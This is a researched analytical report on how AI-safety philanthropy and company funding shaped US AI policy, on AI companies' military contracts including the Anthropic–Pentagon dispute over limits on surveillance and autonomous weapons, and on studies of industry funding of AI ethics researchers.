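Funders of AI research also pay some of the people who advise American lawmakers and officials. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows (temporary staff paid by an outside organisation) in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It also described large grants to two think tanks, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Critics have since cited these payments to explain much of American AI policy.

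### How Horizon places fellows

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started as an Open Philanthropy project. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped recruit staff for CSET and found it risky to hire technical experts with no policy experience. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he ran the fellowship independently while Open Philanthropy incubated it. Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million for the first class, in 2022.

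Horizon trains its fellows part-time for about ten weeks. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot says the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on.

Bordelon found that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators whom then-majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at RAND and CSET.

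Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give AI "one shot" and then move on. The claim that one issue crowds out others is more plausible for legislators' time than for donors' money, because a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings.

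Other critics objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. He described the programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That overstates the industry's role, since a philanthropy was paying, but Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from.

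### What Horizon and the host offices replied

Zwetsloot said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Horizon says it refuses donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes through the fellowship. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said his organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

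The host offices mostly described limited roles for their fellows. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Three months earlier, Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023) had reported that two of his regular staff would lead his AI work, which independently supports his office's account. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond.

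The denial about screening needs some qualification. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that candidates could include people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-run effects of technology, and that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Three years later, an effective altruism opportunities board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading "Global catastrophic risks".

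Horizon can recruit many people with similar concerns without testing anyone's beliefs. As an invented example, suppose 50% of applicants from such a board and 10% of other applicants worry about extinction. If Horizon chose equal numbers from each group and ignored their opinions, 30% of its fellows would worry about extinction. However, some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

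### Whether the fellows changed policy

The fellows had opportunities to influence policy. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress, and photographs show two of them inside a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. There is much less evidence that any of them changed a bill or a rule.

The clearest examples concern export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner found profiles on Horizon's site of one fellow who did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. National security hawks want the same controls to slow China's military, so both offices might have done this work without a fellow. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American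 buyers priority for top chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

A better test would compare offices that took a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but found no match. If both groups sponsored much the same bills, the fellows probably had little effect on the agenda, though they may have improved the drafting.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and CSET

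Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. He used it for a policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023. Open Philanthropy lists three gifts from 2024, totalling $13.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* adds $2.5 million. These six gifts total $32 million, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Bordelon also reported $10 million for biosecurity in May 2023, which matches none of the six in both date and purpose. If it was a separate gift, the total is $42 million.

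The two recorded gifts of 2023 totaled $16 million, far less than US government funding of RAND, which averaged about $280 million a year, but they could have been a large share of what RAND spent on AI policy. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing the institute's analysis.

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy much more heavily. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the $55 million grant that launched it in 2019, with Matheny as founding director. Good Ventures lists a further $8 million, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.9 million. The three grants total $101.9 million, which is consistent with the "over $100 million" reported in an article on CSET's website, though Bordelon's figures total $97 million. According to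 the article, the money would last through 2025, which averages about $14.6 million a year over seven years. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant of $275,000 to CSET in 2024, about 2% of that average.

CSET's spokesperson said the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. That reply concerns the centre's findings, but Open Philanthropy had already affected the agenda when it decided that a centre on security and emerging technology should exist and helped to create one.

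Open Philanthropy said it made the first RAND gift because Matheny's past work had impressed it. This is unusually direct evidence that a funder selected a recipient for work it already liked. It shows that a donor could give more influence to views it already knew by funding someone who held them and letting him decide how to spend the money, though not that Matheny changed his views to get it.

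A 2020 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) went specifically to Paul Scharre, a researcher already well known for his work on autonomous weapons, who later advocated licensing advanced AI. The grant may have helped draw him towards frontier AI, or he may have taken up the subject anyway. CNAS told Bordelon that it takes no institutional positions on policy.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

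President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. RAND advised on the order, and Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week.

How much RAND wrote is less certain. Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior RAND information scientist and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, who strongly opposed the order and was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, included both accounts in a 2024 letter to RAND. The letter does not reproduce any draft.

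Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel about six weeks before the signing. If true, this is good evidence that RAND and the White House agreed, but weaker evidence that RAND wrote the order, because an adviser who has seen a draft can recommend what it already contains.

The claim that Open Philanthropy's money produced the drafting is an inference. In April 2023, the month of the first gift, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the proposal was not final. A detailed plan takes time to write, so Alstott probably held his view before the gift arrived. He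 and Matheny had also worked together in the Biden White House. The money may have let RAND do more of this work, but there is no sign that it changed either man's views.

Members of Congress also scrutinized RAND's connections. In late 2023, House lawmakers told NIST, the federal standards agency, to hold recipients of AI safety money to normal scientific standards, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

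### What became of the policies

Licensing was the main proposal that critics tied to the network. Raji thought licences would entrench the largest companies. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. The two companies that critics expected to benefit disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

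| Policy | Link to funded staff | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to develop advanced AI | RAND staff recommended them; Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow | Not in the order |
| Reports to government on powerful models and large computing clusters | RAND reportedly helped to draft section 4 | In the order, which Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| Limits on chip exports to China | A CSET researcher helped to design them; two fellows worked on the subject | Biden adopted them; Trump's administration rescinded one of the rules |
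| Priority for American chip buyers | Banks had a Horizon fellow, whose role is unknown | In the Senate's version of the 2025 defence bill |
| Protections for workers, civil rights and privacy | Critics feared that these would lose attention | In separate sections of the order |

The order also addressed present harms by directing the Labor Department to publish best practices for employers, the Justice Department to report on AI in criminal justice, and the White House budget office to review the personal data that agencies buy. Critics can fairly argue that most of the provisions on present harms were weaker than Section 4, which put reporting duties on companies, because they directed agencies to write guidance or reports.

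Neither Open Philanthropy's supposed network nor the advocates focused on present harms got much from Congress. *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), the House Science Committee's paper for a January 2026 hearing, describes an earlier congressional report with 89 recommendations, including more computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and better evaluations of AI. Congress did address one present harm in 2025 by passing the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. But Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) judged that Congress had failed to regulate AI in any meaningful way by early 2026. Public Citizen is not a neutral judge, since it helped to organise a Capitol Hill briefing on present harms in 2023.

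Stricter rules later gained support for reasons that had little to do with fellows. A 2026 press article on the website of Encode, an advocacy group, says the Trump White House was considering government testing and approval of AI models before release. The news came while officials were meeting with companies about the cybersecurity threat from Anthropic's Mythos and other models. Testing and approval would be stricter than the reporting rules in Biden's order, which the Trump administration had revoked.

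### The shortage of technical staff

Bordelon reported that supporters and critics of the network agreed it grew because Washington had too few staff who understood technology. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. One Horizon fellow helped run a federal programme, unrelated to AI catastrophe, that gave out free Covid tests and masks.

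Companies were also ready to supply expertise. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. In 2026 an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws, as Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that when Congress lacks experts, company briefings fill the gap. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, which has an interest in this argument.)

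Removing Horizon's fellows would therefore not have left Congress free of outside influence. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science as other sponsors of fellows. These sponsors are not fully separate from Horizon, which has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the association, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

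The best alternative would be for Congress to pay the fellows itself. Hiring 20 fellows (a hypothetical number) at $105,000 each would cost $2.1 million a year in salaries, a tiny part of the federal budget. The shortage of technical staff is evidence that someone had to pay for them, but not that it had to be a donor with strong views about AI.

### Attacks from the right

In July 2024, Cruz wrote to four agencies to ask how they had completed more than 100 actions under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. He suspected that they had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he also mentioned simpler explanations, such as giving existing staff more duties. He noted that the foundation wanted funding to help support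 1,630 borrowed positions, so the practice was already common in American science.

Some of Cruz's claims were wrong or exaggerated. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Later in 2024, he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the British Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024)).

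The best-documented case of borrowed staff is Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher whom Matheny hired into the Biden White House. Government records cited in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Georgetown kept paying his salary and that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, bore the cost. Buchanan became a leading architect of the chip controls that Anthropic later defended. He said he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

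Horizon has ties to both parties. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, lists Michael Kratsios, now Trump's science adviser, as a Horizon board member. In 2026 Horizon ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, which has its own fellowship for conservatives (Harvard FAS Career Services' *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026)). Some critics see such ties as a disguise. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quotes one attack on the wider movement for hiring Republicans "to claim bipartisanship". On that reading, even a balanced mix of placements would not show that the movement is bipartisan.

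### Horizon's present funders and disclosure

Horizon now says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). This policy still allows gifts from individuals who own shares in AI companies.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile that draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures and an Open Philanthropy fund gave about 40% of it. Another 58% came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money from donors not named in the filings. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be between about 40% and almost all of the total.

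Horizon publishes its fellows' names, but it is harder to find out who ultimately paid them. Cruz's 2024 letter cites an official audit that found federal agencies did not have to report borrowed staff to the government's central personnel office. Cruz asked four agencies for their lists of these staff, but his requests did not change that rule.

### Election money

Donors are also hard to trace in election spending on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that the group had passed at least $5.5 million from other, unnamed donors to political committees that can influence those elections. By October 2026 Anthropic had given at least $40 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI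 president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI says the couple gave in a personal capacity. These donations are good evidence of which laws the donors want, but not of whether funders changed what researchers study or conclude, because the money pays for campaigns and advertisements. Counting it as research funding would also distort the totals, since Anthropic's $40 million is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025.

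## What AI companies did when military contracts met their limits on weapons

AI companies that employ safety researchers also sell to armed forces, and since 2018 several have had to choose between military business and limits they had set on weapons. If commercial interest drives these companies, they should take military work whenever they expect the revenue to outweigh the loss of other customers and staff. A company acting on principle should keep the same limit even as doing so hurts its business more. If employee pressure drives the decisions, companies should change course after protests.

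### Google's pledge and OpenAI's ban

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. This pledge was narrower than the one employees had requested, because Google could still help armed forces with cybersecurity and training.

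Google took on Project Maven before its employees protested and withdrew afterward, so employee pressure explains the withdrawal better than principle does. Commercial interest explains it almost as well, because Google made nearly all its money elsewhere and losing skilled engineers could have cost it more than the contract was worth.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values, including on national security. They may have sincerely changed their minds as competition between countries grew, but military customers had also become more valuable. In a 2024 study for Brown University's Costs of War project, the anthropologist Roberto González put the combined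 ceilings of the five largest US military contracts with big technology companies between 2018 and 2022 at $53 billion or more. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the companies may have received much less.

OpenAI also loosened its limits on military use. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. It then dropped those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or injure people, and said the change would allow work such as cyber defence. In December 2024, it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. Pressure from staff who wanted stricter limits cannot explain why either company loosened its own, though both may have judged that another staff revolt like the one over Maven was unlikely.

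In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept later sued for records of the companies' military work. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the records show close ties between the military and all four companies.

### The uses Anthropic refused

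Anthropic was a willing military supplier before its dispute with the Pentagon. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

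In such warfare, Claude itself could pick the target and launch the strike, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in a parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two sides still disagree about what else Anthropic prohibited. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which approves of the government's victory, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted. Michael may have been describing older terms, since Anthropic agreed during the negotiations to drop most of its restrictions.

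Those negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from December to March.

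Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. Because this second objection depended partly on the quality of current models, Anthropic could drop it if a later model performed well enough. This is a weaker commitment than the one Google's employees wanted in 2018.

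The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who would decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the military. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. A commander could reasonably object to that arrangement.

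The argument got worse because an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an actual operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Pentagon officials took this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in future. Judge Lin noted that nobody had identified any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

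### The government's penalties

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

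Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic under two laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage or manipulation.

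Government lawyers later defended a much narrower ban than the one first announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool to write software for a military system. By then, the original announcement had led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with worries, and one partner to replace Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

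Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A hypothetical loss of $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the two-year Pentagon agreement. Amodei had publicly said that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. Each statement suited its audience, but both could be true, because Amodei was describing the narrower ban and counting customers, while Anthropic was estimating for the court how much revenue it would lose if all the penalties survived.

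### Terms that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff on 27 February, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". He runs a competitor of OpenAI, so his description needs checking against the contract.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain limits. On 8 July it published principles that bar the military from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for high-stakes automated decisions or "to direct autonomous weapons systems" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). These are close to the two limits for which the government punished Anthropic.

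If a contract bars autonomous weapons only where existing law or Pentagon policy requires human control, the Pentagon gives up nothing by signing it and can relax the limit by changing its own policy. A flat ban would be a real concession, and would suggest that the Pentagon could accept Anthropic's limit and objected to something else about the company.

Commercial interest easily explains OpenAI's timing, since its rival had just lost a large customer. OpenAI may also have set its limits out of conviction, if they are as firm as it says. There are also signs of pressure from employees. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March. OpenAI published its principles four months later, but other events in those months could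 explain them just as well. OpenAI may simply have wanted to match a limit that had proved popular.

Google and xAI are harder to judge. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had raised no such concerns suggests that they accepted his terms, but he said it while trying to win a negotiation.

### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington, because different courts review the two laws.

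| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main finding | The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude would refuse military tasks |
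| Practical effect | The broad ban is unlawful | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it |

Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The Pentagon had tolerated the two limits for about two years without calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a danger, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Officials were soon discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cyber abilities. The judge considered this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She also noted that Anthropic could neither change nor shut down a model after delivering it.

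In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the motive did not matter under the other law. He saw training Claude to refuse some tasks as a way of manipulating how the product works, even if Anthropic had "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a delivered model, but the majority found it sufficient that the company trained Claude and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

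The D.C. Circuit also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Lin viewed the broader penalties differently. The motive matters for research because punishing a supplier for public criticism gives safety staff at every company with a military contract a reason to keep quiet. Staff can speak more freely if officials punish only a refusal to accept terms, though their employer still has a contract to protect.

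The Washington exclusion was still in force in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three earlier cases.

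The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said on 20 November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker reports that the department had relied on Claude during the Iran war, even after the talks collapsed.

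### Why Anthropic refused

The refusal is strong evidence against a simple profit motive. Amodei had heard the threats two days earlier, so he knew Anthropic was risking much more than one contract.

When the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion in April, it cited evidence that the refusal had also benefited Anthropic financially. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude's app had reached second place in the App Store, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court also cited a trade journalist's suggestion that the lost $200 million might prove excellent marketing.

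The dispute also did not stop Anthropic from raising money. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). They lost most of that gain the next morning. The listing shows that Anthropic could survive the penalties, but not that the refusal helped it, because investors may have wanted shares in a fast-growing company despite the dispute.

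These gains came after the decision, and a company can benefit from a choice it made for other reasons. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so its leaders could have foreseen that refusing would win approval from customers and recruits, and that giving in would damage its reputation for caution.

The best evidence that Anthropic acted on principle predates the publicity. Its military terms included both limits from the start, when few people outside the negotiations would have known about them. Amodei gave his reasons in private emails and offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to do this. But Anthropic lost almost nothing by having the limits until the Pentagon objected, so including them shows little about what it would have given up to keep them.

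The explanation that Anthropic acted on principle fits less well with its flexibility during the talks. It gave up most of its other restrictions, and Michael thought a deal was close even after the designation. If Anthropic was willing to grant exceptions by telephone, as Michael claims, its limits were less absolute than its public statements suggested. The final draft of the contract would help settle this by showing whether Anthropic or the Pentagon had changed its position.

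Judge Lin's account of the talks includes no protest by Anthropic's staff before the refusal. Employees may still have influenced the decision without protesting. Many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and its leaders could expect some to leave if it dropped the limits. Internal messages about likely resignations, or a similar refusal by a company whose staff did not care about such limits, would help show whether the leaders acted from this pressure or from sincere belief.

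### What happened to research on autonomous weapons

Anthropic presented its argument about weapons as a research finding. It told the Pentagon that its training and testing showed Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin's statement of the facts includes this conclusion but no description of a test and no error rate, so readers can't tell from it how unreliable Claude was or how much better a model would have to become before Anthropic would change its position.

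A useful evaluation would measure mistakes with and without human review. If a model wrongly marked a civilian vehicle as a target once in every 1,000 decisions, and a military used it for 50,000 decisions, it would make 50 such mistakes. If human reviewers caught 80% of them, ten would remain. These figures are invented, but real ones would let outsiders judge whether the Pentagon or Anthropic was being unreasonable, and whether a hurried human reviewer adds much protection.

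Anthropic's researchers would struggle to produce such figures for military use. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the military uses Claude. The military version has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The Pentagon and cloud providers run their own tests before approving a model. The military therefore holds much of the evidence on whether the model is safe for its purposes, while also wanting to be free to use it. Anthropic could still run simulated tests and publish the results.

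Staff have given little testimony about which weapons topics they may study. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the California court that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" and "professional debate". The passages Judge Lin quoted do not describe a manager stopping a project on autonomous weapons. In April the appeals court found that Anthropic had not shown any chilling of its own speech during the case. But a junior researcher whose team depends on a defence contract is easier to silence than a company with lawyers and a famous chief executive.

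Senior people at AI companies can discuss the subject. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 that covered autonomous weapons, while he was negotiating with the Pentagon. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, leads strategic initiatives on national security at OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast lists her as a speaker at a December event on AI and catastrophic risk. Her experience is relevant, and nothing suggests that her former employer directs her views. Still, companies that hire mainly from defence ministries may employ few people who favour a ban on autonomous weapons.

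The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic creates a chance to check whether military contracts influence what AI companies' researchers publish. Anthropic now has less military business to protect than OpenAI or Google. If fear of losing contracts had been holding its researchers back, one would expect them to start publishing more on the failures of AI in weapons, with no similar increase at the other two companies. The comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic still wants the exclusion lifted and works with other agencies on Mythos. It also has a new reason to publish such research, since evidence that AI weapons are unreliable would support its side of the dispute.

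## What counts of published papers show

Researchers can test whether funding shapes a field by sampling papers or authors, recording each paper's topic and funder, and comparing work paid for by different funders. This method can cover thousands of papers and doesn't rely on what people say about their own motives. It works best for detecting influence on which topics get studied, because a paper's title and abstract usually show its topic. Influence on conclusions is harder to detect because someone must judge whether each conclusion suits the funder.

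A difference between groups of papers could come from selection or influence. Suppose 10% of defence-funded papers on autonomous weapons discuss a ban, compared with 30% of other papers (invented figures). The funded authors may already have discussed a ban in only 10% of their papers before they received the money, or their share may have fallen from 30% while their unfunded peers' share did not. To tell which happened, researchers need to know what each author wrote before the first payment, and none of the counts described here includes that.

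### Company money in four computer science departments

In an early count of this kind, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of 267 research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for awards or grants from 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. They recorded "no" if a CV listed none, and "unknown" if a professor had published too little information to tell.

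Of the 267 professors, 149 could be classified, and 77 of those (52%) had received company money at some point in their careers. Among professors who had written at least one paper on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

The overall share would be 29% if none of the 118 unclassified professors had taken company money, and 73% if all of them had. For the ethics authors, the range is 39% to 71%. Abdalla and Abdalla reported the lower figures alongside the headline ones.

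A broader measure, which also included past jobs, internships and graduate funding, found some financial tie for 84% of the professors who could be classified and for 32 of the 33 ethics authors. These shares are probably too high. One known internship was enough to establish a tie, but ruling out ties required information about a professor's whole career, so professors without ties were more likely to be left unclassified.

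Abdalla and Abdalla concluded that the companies could influence what ethics researchers work on. Their data show that many researchers had a reason to please a company, but not that any did so. They did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, and they counted a grant even if it came years after the ethics paper.

The paper's tables also suggest that the 58% reflects company funding of AI research in general. Among all the professors working on AI whose funding was known, 48 of 83, also 58%, had received company money, so those who wrote about ethics received it about as often as their colleagues. This is evidence against the idea that companies singled out ethicists, though the money could still do harm.

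### How far the tobacco comparison holds

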